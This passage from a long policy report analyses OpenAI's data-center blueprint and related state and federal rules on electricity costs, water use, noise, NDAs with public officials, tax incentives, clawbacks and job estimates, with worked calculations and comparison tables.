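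The orders do not cover much of the country, because most of Texas has its own grid and most of the Southeast has no regional grid operator. New rules could affect OpenAI's sites in Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin, but would not directly affect its planned campuses in Georgia or Milam County, Texas, where households have to rely on state rules.

### Rules that states have already adopted

Most of the strongest protections now in force come from states. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) concludes that the new large-load tariffs are the "most potent" tool available to protect utilities and ratepayers from the cost of failed projects. Some of these protections come from commissions, as in Ohio, and others from legislatures, which can make the terms harder for a later commission to weaken.

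Florida's SB 484 took effect on July 1, 2026. It sets minimum terms that public utilities must include in their tariffs for customers expected to need 50 megawatts or more, half the federal bill's threshold. According to the Compute Law Blog, the law counts all the tenants at one site together, and a customer can't split a site into several small connections to stay under the threshold. But separate sites don't count together, so a company with three 45-megawatt data centers in one county would need 135 megawatts from the grid and still avoid the special terms at all three.

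Texas's SB 6 already makes new large customers accept emergency power cuts. The state commission has also proposed that developers post security of $50,000 for each megawatt they request, according to the Compute Law Blog, which comes to $50 million for a 1,000-megawatt campus. That is enough to discourage a developer from requesting power at five sites and building at only one. But if the campus needed $500 million of new grid equipment, the security would cover only a tenth of it, while the House bill's standard would require assurance for the whole amount.

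California weakened a binding proposal before passing it. State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 57 originally told the state commission to create a special tariff for data centers. Technology industry groups opposed the mandate, and the version that became law in October 2025 only lets the commission study whether data centers shift costs to other customers. A study can support a later tariff, but it does not protect those customers in the meantime, and large campuses sign contracts that last for decades.

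Most state legislatures are out of session in December and will return in January, so the next round of state bills will come at about the time the new Congress begins. Lawmakers who want a model can copy Florida's law, Ohio's tariff or the federal bill's two-part standard.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Whom it binds | Costs it covers | How it is enforced | Status in early December 2026 |
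|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Campus Policy Blueprint | Nobody yet; OpenAI wants its rules to apply to every developer | Developers' electricity costs; grid costs of failed projects | State laws and commission orders, if states adopt them | Proposal |
| White House pledge | Nobody legally; signers make a promise | Electricity costs of signers' data centers | Public pressure | In effect; expanded in July |
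| Ratepayer Protection Act | State commissions and self-regulated utilities, which must consider a standard | Extra plants and lines for new data centers of 100 megawatts or more | State orders, where a state adopts the standard | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate |
| SHIELD Act | State regulators and utilities | No fixed list; creates a separate customer class | State rate cases | Introduced in the House |
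| Senate permitting bill | Data centers, among others | The energy they use | Federal law, if enacted | Passed the Senate; now before the House |
| Federal large-load orders | Six regional grid operators | Mainly connection and transmission | The federal commission can require new rules | Pending |
| Florida SB 484 | Public utilities and their customers of 50 megawatts or more | Costs of serving those customers | Mandatory tariff terms | In force since July |
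| Texas SB 6 | New customers of 75 megawatts or more | Security of $50,000 per megawatt under a proposed rule | State commission and grid operator | Law in force; security rule proposed |

### Where the blueprint agrees and where it differs

On electricity costs, the blueprint asks for roughly what the House bill describes, which is that large customers cover their own costs and provide assurance before others take on the risk. According to EconoTimes, the assurance proposal is addressed to state utility commissions, so it leaves them to set the amount of collateral, the length of contracts and the method of dividing costs. The bill's sponsors also want the commissions to decide.

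The blueprint goes further in two respects. It asks states to require assurance, while the federal bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, only asks them to consider it. It also covers subjects the energy bills omit, such as secrecy agreements and public reporting.

Press accounts give few of the blueprint's terms, which makes its shortcomings harder to identify. They report no megawatt threshold, deadline or amount of collateral, and these details determine whether a rule has any effect. Florida's law and the House bill both follow the principle that OpenAI supports, but only Florida's law applies to a 60-megawatt data center. A legislature could set the threshold at 500 megawatts and still claim to have adopted the blueprint.

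The reported proposals also don't mention PJM's auction rules, although OpenAI's promise in Ohio depends on them.

### What other companies promise and do

OpenAI made its pledge in January, about a week after a similar one from Microsoft. Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates for its AI data centers that cover the full cost of new power plants, transmission and grid upgrades, according to TheEnergyMag. The public can check this kind of promise because rate cases record what each company asked for.

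Anthropic's February promise covers a broader range of costs. According to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Commits to Funding Energy Infrastructure and Reducing Water Usage*, Anthropic will cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers. Read literally, this includes higher capacity prices as well as equipment costs. The amount is hard to calculate because it depends on an estimate of what prices would have been without Anthropic's demand.

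Microsoft and Google also endorsed the Ratepayer Protection Act before the committee narrowed it. Davidson reported in July that neither had publicly changed its position. Endorsing a specific bill commits a company more than stating a general principle does, because lawmakers can hold the company to the bill's text. But this bill would have cost the companies little, since each state could decline it.

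In Ohio, however, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that opposed AEP Ohio's 2024 data center tariff proposal by supporting a rival settlement, which the state commission later rejected. They had not yet made their pledges, and a company can reasonably argue that a particular minimum charge is too high. Still, the case suggests that companies readily accept that they should pay their costs but contest how large those costs are and how long they must guarantee them.

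### OpenAI's position on particular bills

OpenAI has backed at least one federal bill, the SPEED Act, which would shorten environmental reviews. The House passed it in December 2025, and it is narrower than the related permitting bill now before the House. OpenAI's position on the energy-cost bills is much less clear. Davidson named Microsoft and Google as supporters of the Ratepayer Protection Act but did not mention OpenAI.

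OpenAI came close to endorsing binding rules in Texas. In an August 7 letter to Governor Greg Abbott, OpenAI (2026) said it was ready to meet the standards he had just set out for data centers and would work with the legislature and the state utility commission. It did not name a bill. It promised that the projects it develops will fully fund the infrastructure costs they cause and will not shift them onto "residential or small-business customers". That last promise does not cover factories and other large businesses, which pay for the same shared lines. OpenAI also said it will "work to support" new power plants, which is a weaker commitment than paying for them.

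The letter also says that Abbott's standards "largely reflect practices already embedded" in OpenAI's projects. If so, the company gave up little by accepting them. Texas would then have a good reason to write the standards into law, because OpenAI could hardly call them unworkable.

### Support for binding rules, or an attempt to shape them

On a generous reading of the blueprint, OpenAI wants binding rules on itself. It has asked state commissions to demand collateral from large customers, which would raise its own costs if they agreed. It published the blueprint after an election in which voters had turned against data centers, when it would have been easier to promise good behavior and ask for nothing more. A company that expects to build for many years may also prefer firm rules to the risk of a later moratorium.

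The more skeptical reading is that strict rules were coming anyway and OpenAI wanted to influence them. The blueprint appeared seven weeks after the House vote, and its cost proposals add little to that bill and the Ohio tariff. It also asks for faster connections, transmission upgrades and tax credits, all of which help developers. Sending the cost rules to the states also means dozens of separate proceedings, and most consumer groups can't afford lawyers and expert witnesses for all of them, as a large company can.

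The skeptical reading better explains why OpenAI chose these proposals, though the generous one may well describe what some people at OpenAI intend. Neither motive makes the proposals bad. A legislator can adopt the collateral rule, set the amount without OpenAI's help and refuse the tax credits.

OpenAI's conduct in 2027 will provide better evidence. Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports of the issues and bills they worked on, but they don't have to disclose which side they took. The report for October through December is due on January 20. State rate cases are more revealing, because a company that intervenes has to tell the commission which terms it supports. If a commission proposes collateral for the full cost of a campus's equipment, OpenAI can support it, stay silent or pay an expert to argue for less.

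## Water, noise and public disclosure

State commission filings record electricity costs, but people who live near a campus often have no equivalent record of its water use or noise. The blueprint proposes that developers across the industry publicly disclose information on water, energy, noise and hiring, EconoTimes reports, and it would limit the NDAs they sign with public officials. The NDA limits would mostly affect what the public can learn before officials vote on a campus, and the disclosures would cover the campus once it exists.

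### What developers would report

OpenAI's promises for its own campuses are the best available guide to what such reports might contain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reproduces these promises, which are to write a separate water plan for every campus, favor closed-loop cooling or other low-water methods, and report each site's water and electricity use. The site-level figures are the useful part, because a town can't tell from a company-wide total how much of its own aquifer a campus uses.

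In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI has promised to publish these figures once a year. Annual figures could hide the days of highest use. A campus that used 100 million gallons a year, all of it on the 100 hottest days, would average about 274,000 gallons a day over the year. But the town would have to supply a million gallons on each of those hot days, when residents are also watering their lawns.

The AI Now Institute wants states to require monthly energy and water reports from all large electricity customers and to run a public website with information on every data center, funded by a fee on operators. It cites a California bill, AB 1577, that would make monthly reports a condition of a permit and require them to cover waste heat and on-site power generation as well. Monthly figures would show the summer peak. A state could also ask for the highest single-day water use, which determines how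 big the town's pumps and treatment plant have to be.

Such bills have had mixed success. Climate XChange's *State Policy Toolkits for Data Center Regulation* lists a Virginia bill on publishing impact study results, which failed in 2025, and an Illinois bill on disclosing efforts to reduce those impacts, which legislators proposed in 2026. Local governments could use the data. Harrington, Coleman and colleagues (2026), who worked for a year with three small cities in Minnesota, note in *Data Centers, Water, and Energy* that there is still little research on data centers.

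### How cooling uses water

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. In a modern AI data center, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips, picks up the heat and carries it to a heat exchanger. The same liquid then returns to the chips. This closed loop needs only small top-ups after the first fill.

The heat still has to leave the building, and how it leaves determines how much water the campus uses. A cooling tower evaporates some water, which removes a lot of heat cheaply. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow air over sealed pipes. On hot days it may need help from a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. The term "closed-loop" doesn't guarantee low water use, because an operator can connect a closed loop at the chips to an evaporative tower outside. A water plan should therefore specify how the heat leaves the site.

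Physics puts a rough ceiling on evaporation. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules:

3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 liters, or about 0.4 gallons, per kilowatt-hour

A campus that draws one gigawatt produces 24 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Removing all of that heat by evaporation would take about 9.5 million gallons of water a day. This is consistent with the warning in *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (Horwitt and Raffensperger, 2026) that a single data center may use millions of gallons a day.

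Dry cooling avoids nearly all of this water use but takes more electricity, and it needs the most on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is already short of power. It also shifts some of the water use to power plants, many of which use water to cool steam. An efficient gas plant with a cooling tower evaporates about 0.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour. The table compares the two methods for a one-gigawatt campus that gets all its power from such plants, assuming dry cooling adds 10% to its electricity use.

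| Cooling method | Water used on site, per day | Water used at power plants, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | Up to 9.5 million gallons | 4.8 million gallons | Up to 14.3 million gallons |
| Dry, with a closed loop | Close to zero | 5.3 million gallons | About 5.3 million gallons |

Dry cooling saves far more water on site than it adds at the power plants. But the plants supplying a campus that uses almost no water itself could still evaporate five million gallons a day. Coal and nuclear plants typically use more water per kilowatt-hour than efficient gas plants, while wind turbines use practically none. If a developer publishes how much electricity it uses and where the power comes from, anyone can estimate this off-site water use.

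### OpenAI's claims about water

OpenAI has claimed that its closed-loop campuses will use only a fraction of the water their host communities use, according to *OpenAI Details Community-Focused Plans for Stargate AI Infrastructure Campuses*. OpenAI expects its Pike County campus to use about as much water as an office building once the cooling system is full, and says it will publish the expected amount when the design is final. An office of 500 people would use 7,500 gallons a day at 15 gallons per worker.

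The design of OpenAI's first large campus, in Abilene, Texas, makes the claim plausible. Crusoe, which built the campus for Oracle and OpenAI, has said that the closed loop in each of the eight buildings takes about a million gallons to fill, for a one-time total of about 8 million gallons. With purely evaporative cooling, a campus of Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts could use more than 11 million gallons a day. But the fill figure comes from the developer and covers only one part of the system. A year of meter readings would be much better evidence of the campus's water use.

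The Compact doesn't require OpenAI to publish those readings, because it covers only future campuses that the company owns and operates. It doesn't cover the project in Saline Township, Michigan, either. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* reports that residents there have complained about the project's effect on their water supply and power grid. OpenAI went further in its August letter to Texas Governor Abbott, promising "accurate and timely information" about its projects, including their electricity and water use. A state law similar to the blueprint would cover the Abilene and Saline campuses regardless of who owned them.

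Water use depends heavily on the cooling method. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, used about 355 million gallons in 2021, or nearly a million gallons a day. That was more than a quarter of all the water used in the city. In a city of a million, the same amount would be a small share of total use, so "a fraction of the community's use" is a poor standard for a water plan. A limit in gallons, with a lower one for droughts, would be easier to check.

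Newton County, Georgia, where Meta has built a data center, is often cited as a warning. Horwitt and Raffensperger quote a 2025 New York Times report on damaged wells and a possible water deficit there by 2030. Water rates were due to rise 33% over two years. A countywide deficit can have other causes, such as population growth, and residents can't tell how much a data center contributes without figures for each large user. OpenAI reported in January that its partners in Wisconsin have promised at least $175 million for local infrastructure upgrades and water restoration. Restoring a wetland can help a watershed, but it doesn't reduce the amount of water a campus draws from the town's supply.

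### Where the noise comes from

Most of a campus's steady noise comes from fans and chillers, which run day and night. Dry coolers save water but have to move a lot of air, so they can be louder. Transformers add a low hum at 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the grid. Some campuses also run gas turbines on site, which can be their loudest equipment.

Backup generators make noise when operators test them, typically about once a month each. If a campus tested 200 diesel generators one at a time, for half an hour each per month, an engine would be running for 100 hours a month. The batteries that OpenAI plans to use for backup in Georgia would avoid this noise.

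Noise also increases as a campus grows. Decibels are logarithmic, so doubling the number of identical machines adds 3 decibels, and 100 of them are 20 decibels louder than one. People hear an increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness. Doubling the distance from a small source reduces the noise by about 6 decibels, but noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly.

### How a campus can pass a noise test and still disturb people

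Many local ordinances limit noise at the property line, for example to 55 decibels by day and less at night. An inspector places a sound meter there for a set time. The meter usually applies "A-weighting", a correction that reduces low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. It then averages the sound energy over the measurement period.

A-weighting can make a deep hum look harmless. At 63 hertz it subtracts about 26 decibels, so a 70-decibel hum counts as 44 and falls well under a 55-decibel limit. A-weighting suits quiet sounds in general, but low frequencies pass through walls and windows better than high ones, so a neighbor indoors may hear the hum and little else.

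Averaging does something similar to short, loud events. Suppose the property line is at 45 decibels all day except for a half-hour generator test at 70. The average over 24 hours is:

10 × log₁₀[(23.5 × 10^4.5 + 0.5 × 10^7) ÷ 24] ≈ 54 decibels

The campus passes a 55-decibel daily limit, even though it was more than five times as loud as usual during a half-hour test. Some studies report the median level instead, which the test would not change.

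A county can deal with both problems in its ordinance by adding a separate limit for low frequencies, measuring over an hour rather than a day, and capping the maximum level during generator tests or restricting the tests to weekday afternoons. If the blueprint's reporting rule only required "noise data", a developer could comply by reporting a single A-weighted annual average, from which the neighbors would learn almost nothing.

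### When the noise studies would appear

Press accounts disagree about when OpenAI will publish its noise studies. Deutscher reports that OpenAI will share construction plans and noise projections before construction begins. Slashdot quotes OpenAI as promising construction plans and independent noise studies "before operations begin and annually afterward", and EconoTimes gives the same timing. The company's own wording, which sets the later deadline, should settle the matter.

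The two dates can be several years apart. Before construction, a noise study is a computer model, and a bad result can still lead the developer to move the fans or choose quieter ones. By the time a campus is ready to open, the buildings and cooling equipment are in place, and the remaining options are mostly walls, silencers and restricted hours. Read literally, the sentence would even let OpenAI publish its construction plans after it had finished building. OpenAI can't intend that, since it promises to involve residents while plans can still change. The August letter to Texas suggests that OpenAI means to start sooner, since it describes site-specific protections against noise and other local effects as part of project planning.

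A county doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's intentions. It can ask for three studies:

- Before the zoning vote, a measurement of how loud the site is already, together with a model of the finished campus at full load.
- When each phase opens, a measurement with all the equipment running, which shows whether the model was right.
- Every year after that, a measurement at the nearest homes as well as the property line.

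The county should also choose the consultant and bill the developer. A consultant who depends on data center companies for work has a reason to make assumptions that favor them, even if the developer calls the study independent.

### How common NDAs are

In Virginia, the country's largest data center market, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to AI Now. The count appears to come from research that Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby described in the Virginia Mercury in April 2025. NDAs were normal among these localities, but the count doesn't show what share of individual projects had one, and other states may differ.

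Hawkins (2026), in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, describes a recent case in Boyce, Louisiana, where several state and local officials were under NDAs while they negotiated with a technology company. The project surprised residents. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy who lives in the area, is among those who objected.

Developers want secrecy partly to keep land prices from rising. According to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, they also argue that NDAs help them avoid breaking insider trading rules. An official who knows that a listed company is about to spend billions could profit from buying shares in it or in a supplier. Once the developer has an option on the land and has announced the project, it no longer has a land price or inside information to protect, so an NDA that lasts until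 the zoning vote needs another justification.

The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against corporate concentration, calls the system "a corrupt regime of secret agreements". That goes too far as a description of every county that signed one, since a small county may have thought it would lose the project if it refused. This pressure is a good argument for a state law barring counties from signing, because a developer could then no longer threaten to move to another county in the state that would sign.

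### Limits that governments have tried

AI Now lists New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois as states where legislators had introduced bills to ban NDAs in economic development. None had passed when it compiled the list, around the start of 2026, and most legislatures have met since. Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (July 2026) covers how states can stop the abuse of NDAs, and Climate XChange recommends that states bar state and local officials from signing them with data center developers.

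Some local governments have acted by themselves. The AI Now Institute gives two examples:

- Big Rapids Township, Michigan, prohibits its employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.
- Pima County, Arizona, still allows NDAs, but they all expire 90 days before a county body votes on the project. The county must then disclose all the details.

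Pima County's rule is the better model for a state that wants to keep attracting data centers. It lets a developer buy land quietly and still gives residents 90 days to study the project before anyone approves it. But the developer may have signed with the utility before the 90 days begin. A state could avoid this by requiring the period to start before the developer signs.

### What OpenAI's NDA promise means

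Accounts of this promise differ too. In Sataua's version, OpenAI only stops requiring NDAs, so it could still sign one with a willing official. The Free Press Journal writes that OpenAI will "largely" stop signing them. OpenAI's text goes further than Sataua's version: "we will not use" NDAs with public officials. But the same sentence allows "narrow protections" for security information, trade secrets, and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". An agreement that protects such information is still an NDA, though a shorter one, so the Free Press Journal's "largely" is fair.

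The exceptions matter beyond OpenAI's own campuses because EconoTimes reports that the blueprint proposes similar limits for the whole industry. Of the three, the security exception is the easiest to defend, since people can judge a rezoning without knowing how a site is guarded. "Trade secret" at least has a legal definition. In most states, it means information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. "Competitively sensitive" is much looser, and a developer could apply it to almost any number that a rival would like to see.

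| Information | Exception a developer might cite | Does the public need it before a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard posts and control-system passwords | Security | No |
| Chip designs and suppliers' prices | Trade secrets | No |
| Expected water use, including the peak day | Competitively sensitive information | Yes, to judge whether the town can supply it |
| Expected power demand | Competitively sensitive information | Yes, to judge what the utility must build |
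| Company that will use the campus | Competitively sensitive information | Yes, to judge whether it keeps its promises |

OpenAI has promised to publish the annual water and electricity use of its own campuses, so it can't make the worst use of these exceptions, which would be to keep those totals secret. But the promise covers actual use once a campus is running, and doesn't clearly extend to the forecasts that officials see while they negotiate. Other developers could withhold even more if a state adopted the exceptions without the reporting rule.

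Companies and governments have already treated such figures as secrets. When a newspaper asked for Google's water records in The Dalles, the city sued the newspaper, arguing that the figures were Google's trade secrets. Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave up in December 2022, after 13 months in court, and released the records. AI Now wrongly describes the case as a suit by Google. Georgia Power also cited trade secrets when it redacted its contract with OpenAI.

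The disputes in The Dalles and Georgia were over trade secret claims, which a ban on NDAs would not prevent. An NDA stops officials from talking, but public records law determines which documents they must release, and it usually exempts trade secrets. A developer can also avoid creating a public record by showing its figures to officials only in person or on a video call, so the AI Now Institute, in *Public Disclosure Laws*, asks states to require digital copies of the documents. It also asks them to ban developers from using shell companies to hide their identity, and proposes a list of facts that can never count as trade secrets, including noise studies, projected and actual water and energy use, tax breaks and jobs.

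A state could keep the blueprint's exceptions but list information that must always be public, such as water forecasts, even if it is commercially sensitive. To withhold anything else, the developer should have to explain in writing what harm disclosure would cause, and the protection should have an end date.

The best objection to disclosing electricity use is that a rival could use a site's power demand to estimate how many chips it holds. But a grid connection of this size is hard to hide for long, and it affects the utility's other customers. For example, the 3,200 megawatts for OpenAI's Georgia campus were public years before the first building was due to open.

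## Tax incentives, jobs and local suppliers

A developer can pay for its campus's substation and still cost the public money if the state exempts its servers from tax. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counts 36 states that offer data centers tax incentives. According to EconoTimes, under the blueprint these incentives would come with public terms, measurable commitments, and clawbacks if a developer falls short. Developers would also tell local suppliers early what they plan to buy, and would use hiring forecasts to help train residents.

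### The two main tax breaks

Most states charge sales tax on business equipment, and an exemption removes that tax from servers and often from software and cooling equipment. Any project that meets the conditions in the law can normally claim the exemption, so the cost to the state grows with the amount companies choose to spend.

A local government that grants a property-tax abatement gives up part of its yearly tax for a fixed period. If a campus owes $10 million a year, a 70% abatement reduces that to $3 million for each year it lasts, such as ten years. Officials typically negotiate an abatement with one developer, so they can write job commitments into the contract. For a sales-tax exemption, the legislature has to write them into the law.

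The following campus is illustrative. A developer buys $30 billion of equipment in a state with a 6% sales tax, and the finished campus has 500 permanent jobs:

tax forgone = 6% × $30 billion = $1.8 billion

$1.8 billion ÷ 500 jobs = $3.6 million per job

If the developer replaces the equipment every five years at the same price, the state gives up another $1.8 billion each time. Over 20 years, the total comes to $7.2 billion, or $14.4 million per job.

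The county may still do well. Suppose it grants no abatement and taxes property at 1% of its value each year, the buildings are worth $5 billion, and the equipment loses a fifth of its original value every year. Over the first five years, the county collects $250 million on the buildings and $900 million on the equipment. This $1.15 billion goes to the county, while the state bears the $1.8 billion loss. Ohio and Wisconsin, where OpenAI has planned campuses, exempt most business equipment from property tax, so a county there would collect little beyond the $250 million.

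Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, does tax the equipment. It expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), or about $3,000 per resident. This revenue explains why some local officials defend an industry that costs their state treasury so much.

### What Virginia and Texas have given up

In November, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programs for the state legislature, published new figures on the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that data centers saved an average of $811.5 million a year in sales tax from fiscal 2021 through 2025. Business activity attracted by the exemption generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents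 for each dollar forgone. The estimate excludes local taxes, including Loudoun County's.

JLARC also found that each $1 million of forgone tax generated 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy (Scott, 2026). That is about $34,500 of forgone tax per job, roughly a hundredth of the figure in the illustrative case. JLARC's figure is probably lower mainly because it includes construction workers and suppliers' employees, while the example counts only permanent jobs at the campus. The exemption can help the economy and still lose the state money, because state taxes take only a small share of any extra economic activity.

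Texas underestimated the cost of its exemption. When lawmakers created it 13 years ago, they expected to lose at most $14 million in a two-year budget, according to Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*. The state now projects a loss of more than $3 billion for 2028 and 2029. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expect it to become the most expensive exemption of its kind in the country. A yearly cap on the total would have limited the loss. None of the blueprint's three reported conditions would do so, because a state could still lose billions after publishing every term and enforcing every promise.

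Several states are repealing or modifying their data center tax exemptions, which could raise the cost of new projects by more than 7%, according to Collins (2026) in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*. Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* that Virginia kept its exemption in June but approved the first statewide tax aimed at data centers' electricity use.

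*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) surveys options including electricity taxes, water fees and taxes on data centers' revenue. An electricity tax would bring in money every year, but the rate would have to be very high to replace the sales tax. To recover $1.8 billion over five years from a campus that draws one gigawatt, the rate would have to be about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, around half of what industrial customers typically pay for power.

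### Whether the data centers would have come anyway

Virginia loses no tax revenue by exempting a data center that would otherwise have gone to another state, so JLARC's 22-cent figure does not prove that Virginia should end its exemption. George Mason University (2022) cites an earlier study that attributed 90% of Virginia's data center activity to the exemption.

If that share still held in the period JLARC studied, then without the exemption Virginia would have collected about $81 million a year in sales tax from the tenth of the industry that would have come anyway, but lost $179 million in other taxes from the rest. If half the industry would have come anyway, the state would have gained about $406 million and lost only about $100 million. On these figures, the exemption pays for itself if more than about 80% of the industry came because of it. Counting local taxes would lower that threshold.

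The 90% figure is hard to believe today, when developers are short of power. OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), a paper on the economic effects of data centers, assumed that a 5-gigawatt center would earn $40 billion a year and cost about $28 billion a year to run. That leaves $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt. If the illustrative $30 billion campus drew one gigawatt, a nine-month wait for a grid connection would cost its owner as much as the sales tax. A state that can connect a campus early therefore has less need to offer an exemption, though it still has some, because a developer with two equally good sites will choose the cheaper one.

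### How a clawback works

Suppose a county grants a tax abatement worth $50 million in return for 500 jobs by the end of the third year. An auditor then finds 300 jobs on the payroll, 40% short of the target. If the contract requires repayment in proportion to the shortfall, the company owes $20 million.

This works only if the contract specifies whether contractors count, what the jobs must pay and how long they must last. Industry representatives told JLARC in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contract workers, so a company could meet or miss the same target depending on whether contractors count.

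Many agreements fail at this first step. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, examined 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers. About half had no job requirements, so a clawback could not recover tax breaks from those companies for failing to create jobs. Together the agreements guaranteed 465 jobs, or about 14 per data center, in exchange for more than $1 billion in forgone local taxes, which is over $2.1 million per guaranteed job. The data centers may employ more people than the agreements require, but the companies could dismiss the extra workers without owing anything.

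### The clawback in Texas

The Texas state exemption requires only 20 permanent jobs at a standard data center and 40 at a very large one. A company that misses its targets has to repay the tax.

*Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026) reports that officials from the state comptroller's office told a Senate committee in July that the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for the tax break. The audits found six in breach. At least four had not created the required jobs, one was too small, and one reported that its power agreement had fallen through. All six have to repay the tax they saved.

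The clawback works when the state checks whether a company met its job and investment targets, but the state has checked few data centers because companies have five years to meet those targets. The tax savings start immediately. A data center that qualifies this month has until December 2031, and by then its owner may have replaced the first servers without paying tax on the new ones either. The comptroller's office also expects about ten more data centers to qualify every month, so in two months the program would add as many as the state had ever audited.

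The audited sites were mostly older ones, so the six breaches don't show that 30% of all the data centers will fail. Newer projects are often larger, so they may fill 40 jobs more easily. They also save far more tax, so each undetected breach costs more.

Clawbacks have two other common weaknesses. If the company that signed the agreement is a subsidiary with no money, the government may win its claim and collect nothing. Requiring collateral helps with this. Officials may also hesitate to enforce a clawback, since that means admitting a deal went wrong and risking a fight with a large employer. An automatic repayment formula can help here.

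A government can avoid having to recover money from a company by paying incentives only after the company delivers. Virginia's 2018 deal for Amazon's second headquarters offered $22,000 per job, up to $550 million for 25,000 jobs, to be paid once Amazon had created them. A state could treat sales tax the same way by collecting it when a company buys servers and refunding it as the jobs appear. Developers would dislike this because it ties up their cash, but a legislature that wants to adopt the blueprint's clawback proposal should still consider it.

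### What "public terms" would need to include

Under a 2021 law, Virginia already publishes a report every two years on the value of its data center tax exemption and the jobs that data centers create (Virginia Department of Taxation, 2024). But the report gives only aggregate figures, so residents can't learn from it what a single campus saved or whether it hired anyone.

Terms for each campus would also show how tax breaks add up. A developer can combine a state exemption, a local abatement and a federal credit, and each government may not know what the others have granted. The Bloomberg Government commentary *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argues that any company that gets federal tax incentives should have to disclose its overlapping state and local deals.

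The commentary was aimed at OpenAI, which asked the White House in an October 2025 letter to extend the federal tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). The credit is worth 35% of a qualifying investment. If it covered all the equipment in the illustrative campus, it would be worth $10.5 billion, nearly six times the sales-tax exemption. In that case, a county that published only its own abatement would show residents only a small part of the public's contribution.

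### What the 40,000 jobs consist of

OpenAI's best-known jobs figure comes from the 2024 paper. In a later submission to the federal government, OpenAI said the paper found that building and running one 5-gigawatt data center "could create or support about 40,000 jobs" in a state. The paper gives two totals for each of 12 states, one for construction and one for each year of operation, and both average roughly 40,000 across the states. Adding them would be a mistake because the construction jobs end.

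Economists divide such totals into three groups. Direct jobs are at the site, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs exist because the workers spend their wages at places such as restaurants and shops. The paper's figures for Georgia show how much the mix changes once the campus opens:

| Type of job | During construction | Each year of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14,000 | 4,000 |
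| Indirect | 8,291 | 26,794 |
| Induced | 21,570 | 15,610 |
| Total | 43,861 | 46,404 |

Fewer than one in ten of the operating jobs would be at the campus. The others are estimates from an input-output model, which uses data on what each industry buys from the others to trace spending through the economy. Such a model can't show whether the people who fill these jobs would otherwise have been out of work. If a cook leaves one restaurant for a busier one near the campus, the model can count the second job without subtracting the first. The paper still labels its operating totals "net new jobs created/supported".

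### How the estimate compares with other evidence

The figure of 4,000 direct jobs, based on 80 employees per 100 megawatts, is reasonable. At the building size OpenAI assumed, a 250,000-square-foot section of the campus would draw about 42 megawatts and employ 33 people, fewer than the 50 in JLARC's typical data center. Capacity's *OpenAI, Oracle, Vantage launch data centre campus in Wisconsin* (2025) reports that the companies expect more than 1,000 permanent jobs at the Port Washington, Wisconsin, campus, a site of nearly one gigawatt. OpenAI's formula gives 800 for a site of that size.

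That forecast can't yet be compared with a settled headcount from a finished OpenAI campus, because the Abilene campus was under construction this summer. The best evidence from working data centers comes from Virginia, and it casts serious doubt on the predicted indirect jobs.

JLARC estimated that operating Virginia's entire data center industry, the largest in the country, supported about 15,000 direct and indirect jobs a year. For every state it covers, OpenAI's paper estimates that a single 5-gigawatt center would support more than 23,000 direct and indirect jobs a year. Virginia's industry already used several gigawatts when JLARC did its study, so a difference in size can't explain most of the gap.

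Microsoft has as much reason as OpenAI to make data centers look good, but it estimates far fewer total jobs for each direct job. Microsoft's *Local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* estimates that the state's data centers will support 5,970 ongoing jobs, including 1,850 in-house jobs, or about 3.2 total jobs for each in-house job. OpenAI's operating estimate for Wisconsin is 9.6 total jobs for each direct job, or 6.8 without induced jobs.

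The likely cause is the $28 billion in annual operating costs that OpenAI put into its economic model. Electricity for a 5-gigawatt center would cost about $2.6 billion a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 4,000 employees at $150,000 each would cost $600 million a year. The paper doesn't itemize the remaining $25 billion or so. If much of it pays for chips from Taiwan or researchers in San Francisco, most of the jobs it supports won't be in Wisconsin or Georgia.

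OpenAI calls its estimates "intentionally low" because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. That is a fair point about the construction total, since a campus may well need new power plants nearby, but it doesn't make the operating total more plausible.

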